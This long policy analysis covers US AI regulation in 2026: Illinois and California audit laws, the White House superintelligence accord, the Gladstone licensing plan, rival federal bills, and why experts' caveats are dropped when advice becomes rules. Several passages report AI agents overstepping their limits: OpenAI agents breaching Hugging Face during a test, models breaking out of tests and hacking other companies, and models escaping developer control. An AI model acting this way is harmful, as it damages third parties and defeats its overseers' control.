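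The Illinois audit closely resembles the one that California's legislators removed from SB 53, but it starts two years earlier than that one would have. As in the California version, an auditor can report that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but cannot fault a company that never promised the test. Under a federal draft bill, auditors would also have assessed whether the safeguards were adequate, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains.

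This limit may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. Transformer took their support as a sign that they did not expect the law to be burdensome. The American Innovators Network, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and other technology trade groups opposed the bill, but the Illinois House passed it unanimously.

The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, also backed the RAISE Act and SB 315. Scott Wisor of the project called SB 315 "the next step in AI safety". The campaigns in the three states therefore shared a supporter, but that does not show who wrote the audit clause or whether the work of Fathom or AVERI influenced it. AVERI got part of what it wanted, since the audits are compulsory but cover only the largest developers.

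Transformer listed auditor accreditation, safety standards and compulsory model evaluations as steps that states could still take. California has started on accreditation. Illinois requires audits and California will approve auditors, so each state has enacted half of a working system. Illinois's audits begin in the same year that California's criteria are due, so a developer could hire a California-approved organisation for its Illinois audit. Whether developers do so will depend largely on whether customers, insurers or regulators come to expect it.

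### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

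The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. As under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the company's system works as the company designed it. The auditor reports to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not define what the auditor may see or commit the companies to publishing the reports.

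Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it adds no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now they choose their own auditors and write the standards for the audits.

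Nothing in the accord shows that its drafters used Fathom's or AVERI's proposals. Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee are familiar from banking and company accounts, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they did. The signatories left room for the accord to become law later, writing that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) noted that two of the federal bills before Congress by December already relied on independent verification organisations.

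### The year-end deadline

In October the administration announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the accord. Hashim and colleagues wrote the next day that the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

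The White House described this as an agreement rather than an order. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, in which the companies agreed to set up an internal team by that date and to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same day. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, also reports that the two sides agreed to dates for a "nonbinding accord".

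A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, without completing an audit, giving the auditor access to its most capable model or announcing what the auditor will examine. The deadline for hiring the auditor also falls a month before the minimum standards for the controls it will assess are due. An auditor that starts early could help the company design better controls, but would then have to judge its own advice.

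Neither the accord nor the quoted parts of the statement set a penalty for missing the date. The most plausible legal route is indirect, through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the Cato Institute, that the commission could punish companies that break these public promises. If a company advertised that an independent auditor was checking its models when it had hired nobody, the commission would have a fairly clear case.

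The commission would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an undemanding auditor, because that company would have done what it promised. It would also struggle to enforce a promise that a company "will aim to" do something, because the company can keep that promise by trying. The administration has other ways to apply pressure, such as public criticism or the loss of government contracts, but these depend on what officials want at the time, so a developer with good political connections might have little to fear from them.

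### An immature profession

Commenters on the California Report had already objected that AI evaluation has no agreed standards. The December deadline makes this problem urgent, because companies have to hire auditors a year before California must publish its criteria for approving them. If the first audits are poor, the public may trust a company more than it should, a worry Newsom also had about SB 1047.

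A 2026 investigation shows how hard it is for investigators to be independent of the company they examine. METR studied how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. One model METR used in the investigation was from the same family as a model that had taken part in the attack.

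Few nonprofits could have paid that amount, so a ban on such help might have prevented the investigation. But the arrangement left METR dependent on the company it was investigating. A model from the same family might also share the faults an investigator is looking for. SB 813 does not mention free access to models, though the agency could treat such access as a financial relationship that an auditor must manage.

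Supporters of audits can answer that waiting for mature standards also has drawbacks. A law that prescribed every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, as National Law Review points out, while an outside assessor can adapt its methods. People also have little reason to train as AI auditors until someone is obliged to hire them. Illinois's 2028 start date gives them a reason to train and some time to do it. METR's investigation also supports their case, since it showed that an outside group can do substantial work when a company cooperates.

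The reply is most convincing for audits of internal controls, where an auditor mainly has to read records and question staff. It is much harder to show that passing a test means the model is safe, and audits cannot settle this while researchers disagree about the tests. Lawmakers in Illinois and California, and the drafters of the accord, chose the easier task of auditing internal controls. Their audits may be reliable fairly soon, but they will reveal less about danger than the word "audit" might suggest.

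Auditors who go further will need standards, and it matters who writes them. At ACGIH, employees of Dow and DuPont drafted exposure limits for their employers' own chemicals. The accord risks a similar conflict of interest by leaving standards to the companies. SB 813 instead requires the state to convene working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have good reason to object to a standard that favours one of them, but much less reason to object to a lenient one that suits them all.

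## Licensing proposals: the Gladstone report and what came after

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, published a plan for the US government to license the most advanced AI models. The State Department had commissioned the plan, but Congress never acted on it, and an executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. By early December 2026, however, a senator had proposed a licensing law.

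Reports that officials set aside are harder to find than those behind well-known rules, so a study of successes alone would overstate how often governments adopt outside advice. The Gladstone report had a government client and wide press coverage, but the government did not adopt its main proposal.

### What Gladstone proposed

The State Department ordered the work in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Gladstone was then about a year old and specialised in writing such reports and briefing officials. Gladstone spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than 200 people in governments, cloud computing companies, safety organisations and AI labs.

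*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposes that in the first one to three years the executive branch would monitor the field, impose interim safeguards on developers and control exports of chips and other supplies. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and grant licences, and would make developers liable for damage under both civil and criminal law. Treaties and an international agency would later extend the system abroad.

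The authors based their example of a licensing regime on "breakout time", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. They aimed for 18 months to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under worst-case assumptions. A simple calculation, not Gladstone's own, shows what such a target involves. Suppose the model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train. At full speed, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.5 × 10^22 operations in 78 weeks. The number of chips that could train the model in 18 months is

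(2 × 10^25) ÷ (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 1,350

Regulators would therefore have to control access to any cluster larger than about 1,350 of these chips. President Biden's 2023 order called only for reports, and only on clusters more than 200 times as fast. If better algorithms then halved the operations needed, 1,350 chips could finish in nine months, and regulators would have to halve the limit to keep the time at 18 months.

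Harris and colleagues expected regulators to choose their own numbers and update them. They also wrote that the timescale and degree of risk were "highly uncertain", that too much regulation might harm innovation, and that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed vetting by specialists. Like Congress in the 1996 pesticide law, they treated uncertainty as a reason for a wide margin of safety. But Gladstone had no measurement of danger comparable to the dose from animal tests that pesticide regulators could divide by ten.

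The executive summary cites four sources for its opening claim about catastrophic risks: an earlier Gladstone survey, a theoretical paper on power-seeking, a 2022 tweet about malware, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sources like these, and interviews, are good evidence of what insiders fear but much weaker evidence of how likely it is to happen, especially because some insiders work for companies that benefit when people think their products are powerful.

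The report's recommendations were also harder to adopt because its client was the State Department. The department conducts foreign policy, so it could pursue the treaties, but only Congress could create a licensing agency. By contrast, when Kennedy's science adviser recommended locks on nuclear weapons, Kennedy could order them himself.

### "Government commissioned"

According to the plan's first page, Gladstone produced it for the State Department's review, and it does not reflect the views of the department or the government. This is a stock disclaimer rather than a caveat, but it shows readers whose opinion they are reading.

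The press put more emphasis on the fact that the government had commissioned the report. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) mentioned the government at the start of its headline, and VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* named the State Department in its first sentence. Both descriptions are accurate, but a hurried reader could take them to mean that the government agreed with the report.

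Claims Journal also changed the claim in its headline. Gladstone had written of new categories of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks, meaning risks that resemble weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in scale or help someone build them. Claims Journal dropped both qualifiers and wrote that AI "is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction".

Sympathetic readers also judged the report quickly. *AI Safety Action Plan*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day the report was published, praised it as detailed and concrete, though the post's author had read the executive summary and only skimmed the rest.

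### Licensing in Congress before and after the plan

The idea of licensing had reached Washington before the Gladstone report. Anderljung and colleagues raised it in July 2023. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing models as sophisticated as GPT-4 should need a licence from an independent body. In the text published by Blumenthal's office, a licence depends on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reports.

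Proposals in Congress continued after Gladstone's plan came out, but they did not clearly draw on it. Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a framework that Mitt Romney and three other senators published for overseeing the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. With a fifth senator, Maggie Hassan, they turned it into the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced models before deployment, much as the government reviews foreign investments. The senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

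Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would have barred developers from deploying an advanced model commercially until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The version introduced in the U.S. Senate also called for a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, based on the test results. The bill's obvious precursor is the two senators' own 2023 framework, which predates Gladstone's plan.

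Gladstone may have had more influence through conversations with officials than on any policy text. The press release for its later policy guide for Congress quotes Steve Bunnell, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who called the firm "instrumental" in teaching the department's leaders about advanced AI. Gladstone chose to publish this praise, but Bunnell was in a position to know. His comment suggests that Gladstone affected officials' understanding of AI, though it doesn't show whether their actions changed as a result.

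### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in American AI policy to that announcement, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the risks. Some officials began to speak publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them.

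*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an order on frontier models. It cancelled the event after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a scornful word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

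He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It tells security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

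The May draft had contained the same prohibition, so the objectors were not stopping a licensing scheme. The main change Lennett reports is to the period of government access, which had been up to 90 days. The complaint about "doomers" concerned who supposedly wanted the order, which has no bearing on how long officials need to prepare for a new model. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, pointed out that the government took about two months to organise a response to Mythos, twice as long as the order allows.

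Critics disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement would be. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". That same month, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which gave Thierer's view some support. Under a licensing law, the company would at least have known in advance what it had to prove and to whom.

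### A commission that reported one day earlier

The Atlantic Council's AI commission released its core findings on 1 June, the day before Trump signed the order. It found that new models had changed global security and that government and industry needed "structured public-private partnerships" to prepare. The order sets up such a partnership. A reader with only the two documents and their dates could easily conclude that the White House had taken the commission's advice.

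The postponed draft excludes that possibility, at least for the published findings, because the White House had nearly the same text ready in late May. In a collection of reactions written with deBlanc-Knowles and other colleagues, Graham Brookie, who runs the council's technology programmes, said only that the findings had come out the day before "perhaps by coincidence". His restraint is more convincing because he had good reason to claim credit.

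The commission may still have had some influence. Its members included leaders from across the American AI industry and worked for more than eight months, so one of them could have discussed the findings with an official in April. The publication date doesn't show whether this happened. More likely, the resemblance arose because the commission and the White House were both responding to Mythos, which Anthropic announced while the commission was working.

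### Four proposals in late 2026

By early December, members of Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before them, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Anthropic was circulating a fourth. All four would let the government stop a dangerous model, but only one would require a licence for every covered release.

| Proposal | Before release | Who can stop a model | State laws | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
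| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Developer needs approval, and independent organisations evaluate the model | The regulator, by refusing approval | Stronger ones stand | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Model must meet government standards, and officials inside the company test it | The Commerce Secretary | Stronger ones stand | Discussion draft |
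| Revised FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate the model, with no binding federal safety standards | The Commerce Department | Stronger ones stand | Revision of a bill from July |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer tests the model, and outside evaluators review it periodically | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Some are overridden | Private draft |

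(Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill that is also called the SAFE AI Act.)

The proposals differ most when tests are inconclusive, which Anthropic found to be common. Suppose evaluators can neither show nor rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait until the regulator is satisfied. Anthropic's draft would let the developer release the model unless the government persuades a judge that the danger is foreseeable and imminent. Licensing therefore puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, whereas a power to halt models leaves most of it with the public.

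The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits would protect companies from an official who halts a model on a hunch or for political reasons, but they would also require the government to gather evidence on a model that may already be in use.

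Anthropic's draft sets a higher threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk must be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend a model. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, agreed that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered.

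Amodei went further in an outline he published on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline would give the government power to block unsafe models and give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

How well licensing works depends on the agency that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identified this problem in a blueprint from OpenAI that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. A licensing law could instead bar release until the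 agency approved a model, but the same staff shortage would then delay harmless models too.

The SAFE draft comes closest to Gladstone's compute limits. It would let CAISI require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to development, which include compute. But Gladstone wanted to give governments time before a rival or a criminal caught up, while the SAFE draft aims to keep people in charge as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Because of this difference, the resemblance is weak evidence that the SAFE draft drew on Gladstone's plan.

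### Where the proposals came from

Only Anthropic's draft has a documented source in an earlier report. A company spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in Anthropic's "Advanced AI Framework" of June 2026. The link is certain because the same company wrote both texts, but government has not yet taken up the proposals, since no legislator had introduced the draft. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the draft mirrors language in California's laws, including SB 53.

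The sponsors of the other proposals give more general reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer cites recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", and Jacobs cites models that break out of tests and hack other companies. None of the three names a report. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote that he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, which is too broad to trace to anyone.

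Incidents are the best-supported explanation for the change in Congress, since the sponsors themselves point to them. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others also wrote to the Senate that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts made binding federal standards necessary (ARI 2026). But an incident does not explain every bill that follows it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of Hugging Face, but the bill had grown out of a June draft, so the disclosure cannot have been its origin.

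A second bill from the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

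The midterm elections of 3 November explain the treatment of state laws better than they explain the interest in pre-release checks, which was already strong by September. Democrats won both houses, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own obligations. On 19 November Trahan published a revision, without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, that would keep stronger state laws in force.

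Bullock had argued in July that the June draft was worse than no law because it overrode state laws, and the September letter asked Congress to keep state protections. Trahan's revision kept them. She may have been persuaded, or the election may have freed her to do what she already preferred. Her account of the decision, or a draft from October, could show which.

Support from companies made it safer for politicians to propose a power to block models, and Schiff said he was glad that the largest AI companies wanted regulation. He singled out the suggestion of independent monitors inside the companies. The SAFE draft includes a version of this, with government evaluators as the monitors. However, the companies have mostly supported narrower powers than legislators now propose, and technology executives helped delay the June order. Company support therefore explains the timing of the proposals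 better than their content.

On this evidence, outside reports had the least influence on licensing policy. Licensing was already under discussion before Gladstone wrote about it, and the administration rejected it in 2026 even as it responded to the kind of danger Gladstone had described. Gladstone's plan may have made the idea more familiar to the staff who draft bills, but nobody has produced a document that shows this.

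None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats will have 56 senators in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat agrees, they will need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and at least eleven to override a veto. National Law Review notes that Democrats are divided over licensing itself. If Congress passed the SAFE draft early in 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in the second half of 2028.

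## Which caveats survive, and why

| Case | Route | Report to rule | Main caveats | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locks on nuclear weapons | Advice, then a presidential directive | 3.7 years from RAND's memorandum | Available locks are imperfect; different purposes need different locks (both from the White House science adviser) | Turned into a research duty; dropped |
| Workplace exposure limits | Incorporation by reference | 3 years | Values are only guides; trained people should apply them; keep the list current | Dropped; weakened; dropped |
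| Pesticides and children | Campaign and expert study, then a statute | 7 years from the campaign, 3 from the study | Data on children are missing | Turned into a tenfold default |
| Compute thresholds | Research papers, then a US order and an EU law | 4 months to the US order; link to the EU law unproven | Compute is a crude proxy; someone must revise the number | US: weakened; turned into a duty, revoked in 2025. EU: turned into a rebuttable default; turned into a duty |
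| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary practice, then legal duties | 22 months | Tests may be unreliable; outsiders must be able to check; admit it openly if rivals push you past your limits | Turned into a duty; turned into a duty, but weakened for the public; dropped |
| California's expert report | Expert panel, then a bill | 3 months | Third-party assessment is essential; protect independent researchers; be ready to replace the threshold | Weakened; dropped; weakened |
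| Outside audits | Advocates' proposals, then state laws | Under 2 years | Auditors need independence; auditors need access to private information | In California: kept as a criterion; dropped |
| Gladstone's licensing plan | Commissioned report | No rule after 33 months | Risks are highly uncertain; specialists should vet the advice | No rule to compare |

The AI proposals moved faster than the older ones, but speed does not explain what happened to the caveats. President Biden's staff produced an order within four months of the paper that suggested the order's threshold, yet they kept more of the researchers' warnings than OSHA did after three years. Four other explanations are more promising.

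### Caveats written as numbers, defaults or duties

The caveats that survived best became something an official could apply, such as a factor of ten or a presumption that a developer can rebut. This explanation is partly circular, because becoming a number or duty is one way a caveat counts as surviving. It can be tested only where the caveat already had that form in the outside report. The best support comes from the workplace limits, where OSHA copied ACGIH's formula for mixtures but left out its prose warning that the limits are not fine lines between safe and dangerous concentrations.

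Company safety frameworks fit this pattern worst. The EU's Code of Practice reduced RAND's numbered security levels to an example of useful guidance, but it required an "appropriate" safety margin, which is much vaguer. A number is easy to copy into a rule, but it also lets companies work out what compliance will cost and object to the rule.

### Caveats that cost an organised party money

California's SB 53 supports this explanation most clearly. The legislators' own committee attributed the removal of the audits and the bill's other cuts to opponents' concerns. The bill kept most of the scholars' advice in weaker form, whereas OSHA dropped most of ACGIH's caveats. Bargaining seems to weaken caveats, while officials who copy a text in a hurry may omit them entirely.

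The workplace limits are the worst fit, because the caveats that OSHA dropped mostly protected employers. A company would rather have a guide than a compulsory limit, and Senco later fought to recover the exception for mixtures. Employers were organised enough to sue over the 1989 update. But in 1971 OSHA could adopt the limits without a hearing or a comment period, so employers had no formal chance to object.

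Manufacturers accepted the costly tenfold factor in a pesticide law that also freed them from the Delaney Clause. A costly caveat is therefore least likely to survive when the people who will pay for it can influence the text and get nothing in return for accepting it.

Caveats can also fail for lack of a supporter, as the safe harbour for independent researchers may have done in California.

### Summaries and the certainty trough

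A caveat can disappear before anyone has a reason to remove it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied people who built and used nuclear missile guidance systems, asked how closeness to a technology affects confidence in it. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he rejected the expectation that those closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

Donald MacKenzie drew a curve of uncertainty against distance from the research, and called the dip in the middle the "certainty trough". Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they know which measurements were awkward and which assumptions they could not check. Users and managers a step away are the least uncertain, because they are committed to the technology but receive its results without the arguments behind them. Uncertainty rises again among people further out, who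 distrust the institution or favour a rival. Many officials who write rules would be in the trough, and could leave out a caveat in good faith because they see no need for it.

MacKenzie based the curve on several pieces of research, but it is a sketch, not a measured relationship. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the idea by observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found it hard to separate producers from users, because several groups build parts of the same model. The modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at spotting shortcomings in their own models.

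Both accounts help explain the exposure limits. ACGIH's committee warned about its own values, OSHA enforced them as strict limits, and outside critics distrusted them, the pattern MacKenzie described. But Roach and Rappaport's findings suggest that the committee had also missed harm occurring at those limits. A report may omit its most important caveat because its authors have not noticed the problem.

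Much of the evidence that reaches government passes through intermediaries. Kim and colleagues found that US government bodies rely on think tanks even more when the science is highly cited, so officials often learn of important research through someone else's summary. We can't tell from the citations whether those summaries kept the researchers' caveats.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had set up AI committees, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. The committees covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks for every part of the economy. Their accounts of risk were often brief and vague, and only partly matched a list of risks compiled from academic research. This suggests that detail is lost between researchers and legislators. However, some of the difference reflects the different jobs of researchers and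 committees, since the list came from researchers who look for risks, while a state committee may also have been asked how to attract employers.

California's expert report fits this explanation worst. The drafters of SB 53 worked from the scholars' full text, but when they copied a sentence from it, they chose to leave out the caveat about third-party evaluation.

### The need for clear lines

An inspector cannot cite an employer for exceeding an approximate value, and people facing a penalty should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. OSHA therefore had a good reason to turn guides into limits. This also explains why legislators removed some of the vaguer wording from SB 53.

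The pesticide law fits this pattern least well. The EPA, the courts and environmental groups have argued for years about its exception for "reliable data". The law still works to some extent because a specialised agency decides each case. Thousands of employers had to apply OSHA's limits themselves, so they had a greater need for a fixed number. So the need for clear lines depends on who applies the rule.

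It also does not explain every omission. A requirement to review a limit every three years is as clear as the limit itself, but OSHA's regulation did not include such a requirement.

Across the eight cases, cost best explains the changes that legislators made during negotiations. The form of a caveat and the need for clear lines are more useful for explaining rules that officials wrote or copied without much bargaining. Summaries visibly affected press coverage of pesticides and of Gladstone's plan, but there is less evidence that they changed a legal text.

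### What officials want from a report

The American sociologist Carol Weiss spent much of the 1970s studying how officials use social research. Her 1979 essay, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguishes several uses. Officials may have a problem to solve and look for the missing evidence. They may have already made up their minds and want research that supports them. They may also use the existence of a study tactically, for example to put off a decision, regardless of what it finds. Weiss thought research most often enters policy through a slower process she called enlightenment, in which ideas from many studies spread until officials take them for granted and can no longer name a source.

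Caveats fare differently in each situation. Kennedy needed to decide which weapons to lock, so his adviser's reservations about the hardware were useful, and he ordered research on better devices. The two sides in California wanted material to argue with, so the scholars' caveats circulated widely, but as arguments against the bill. If Gladstone affected policy at all, it was probably through enlightenment, where caveats fare worst because nobody is consulting the document. Weiss warned that oversimplified and mistaken findings can spread this way as easily as sound ones.

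Her account is hard to prove wrong, since an observer usually decides which kind of use took place after seeing the result. Officials can also begin with one purpose and end with another. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the political scientist Jordan Tama describes the commission that President George W. Bush created in February 2004, days after testimony that Iraq had probably had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Bush mainly wanted to relieve political pressure in an election year. But when the commission made 74 proposals in 2005, he ordered agency heads to report their plans for each one to a White House adviser, who pressed those who resisted. The FBI gained a national security branch despite its director's opposition. Officials told Tama that the branch would not have been created without the report.

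### Is dropping a caveat a fault?

Authors limit a claim because they think it fails, or might fail, outside those limits. Officials who turn the claim into a rule without the limits overstate what is known, and the people who rely on the rule usually cannot tell. For example, employers and workers could not have learned from OSHA's regulation that many of its values came from analogy with other chemicals.

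Regulators can have good reason to drop a caveat. Readers of a report need to know how confident to be in its findings, but people bound by a rule also need to know what they must do. If OSHA had kept ACGIH's condition that only trained people should interpret its exposure limits, each employer could have hired its own expert to interpret them, and inspectors would have had little to enforce. Elected legislators are also entitled to decide how much risk and cost the public should bear. When ACGIH asked governments to keep its list out of their regulations, it was giving advice about policy, on which its hygienists had no special authority.

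Legislators also add safeguards that the outside authors did not ask for. Congress gave OSHA only two years to use its quick procedure, so the agency could not go on imposing new limits indefinitely without public comment. That deadline later did harm too, by helping to freeze the old limits. The EU let its Commission designate dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, which partly makes up for the threshold's weakness as a measure of risk.

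Leaving out a caveat is much easier to justify when it sets a condition on use than when it states a limit on the evidence. A legislature can decide that an inspector without a hygienist's training may apply an exposure limit, but omitting a caveat about overtime doesn't make a value for an eight-hour shift good evidence about a twelve-hour shift. Even when a limit on the evidence would clutter a rule, officials can put it somewhere users will find it, as Kennedy did by attaching his adviser's paper to the order.

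### How often governments take outside advice

Nobody appears to have measured how often caveats survive across a large sample of reports, but several researchers have counted recommendations. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London studied seven House of Commons select committees, groups of MPs that each scrutinise a government department, and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation, select committees probably produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports between 1997 and 2010, with about 19,000 recommendations to central government. Ministers accepted around 40%, and the government implemented a similar proportion.

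Outside reports in general probably do worse than select committee reports. Ministers are expected to reply to a select committee, whose members can question them again, but they can ignore a think tank.

American researchers have mostly studied temporary commissions, and their results seem to conflict. In a 1975 study of 99 commissions, Thomas Wolanin found that Congress or the president's administration had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half. Amy Zegart found that the government had not carried out the vast majority of proposals that intelligence commissions made in the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

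Part of the conflict comes from what they counted. Wolanin's measure gives a commission credit for one success, however many failures accompany it. Suppose, as an illustration, that every report makes n important recommendations and each has the same independent chance p of adoption. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a commission makes 20 recommendations and each has an independent chance p of success, half of all commissions would have at least one success with p at 3.4%. Independence is unrealistic, because a government that likes one proposal in a report will often like others, and p would then have to be higher to give the same result. Still, a commission can easily count as influential when officials have rejected most of its advice. Wolanin and Zegart also studied different periods and subjects, which may explain part of the difference between their findings.

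To find out what makes a commission influential, Tama collected data on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency in 1981 and the end of 2006. He used statistical tests to separate the effects of several factors, and wrote case studies of eight commissions on terrorism. Commissions created after a disaster or scandal led to more change than those created to promote a policy in quieter times. Those created by the executive branch were also more influential than those created by Congress, which takes longer to appoint members and tends to choose more partisan ones. A narrow mandate helped too, because members could agree more easily.

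By this argument, Gladstone's plan had poor prospects because the State Department ordered it without a disaster to respond to, and its proposals ranged from chip exports to criminal liability. California's panel fits the argument less well, since a law followed within months even though no AI disaster had preceded the panel. Tama's sample also excluded panels formed by the National Research Council, such as the one on children and pesticides, so his results may not apply to scientific reports.

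Tama thinks commissions get their influence mainly from political credibility, especially when respected people from both parties sign a unanimous report, and much less from technical expertise. If officials value the signatures more than the analysis, they have little reason to study the caveats.

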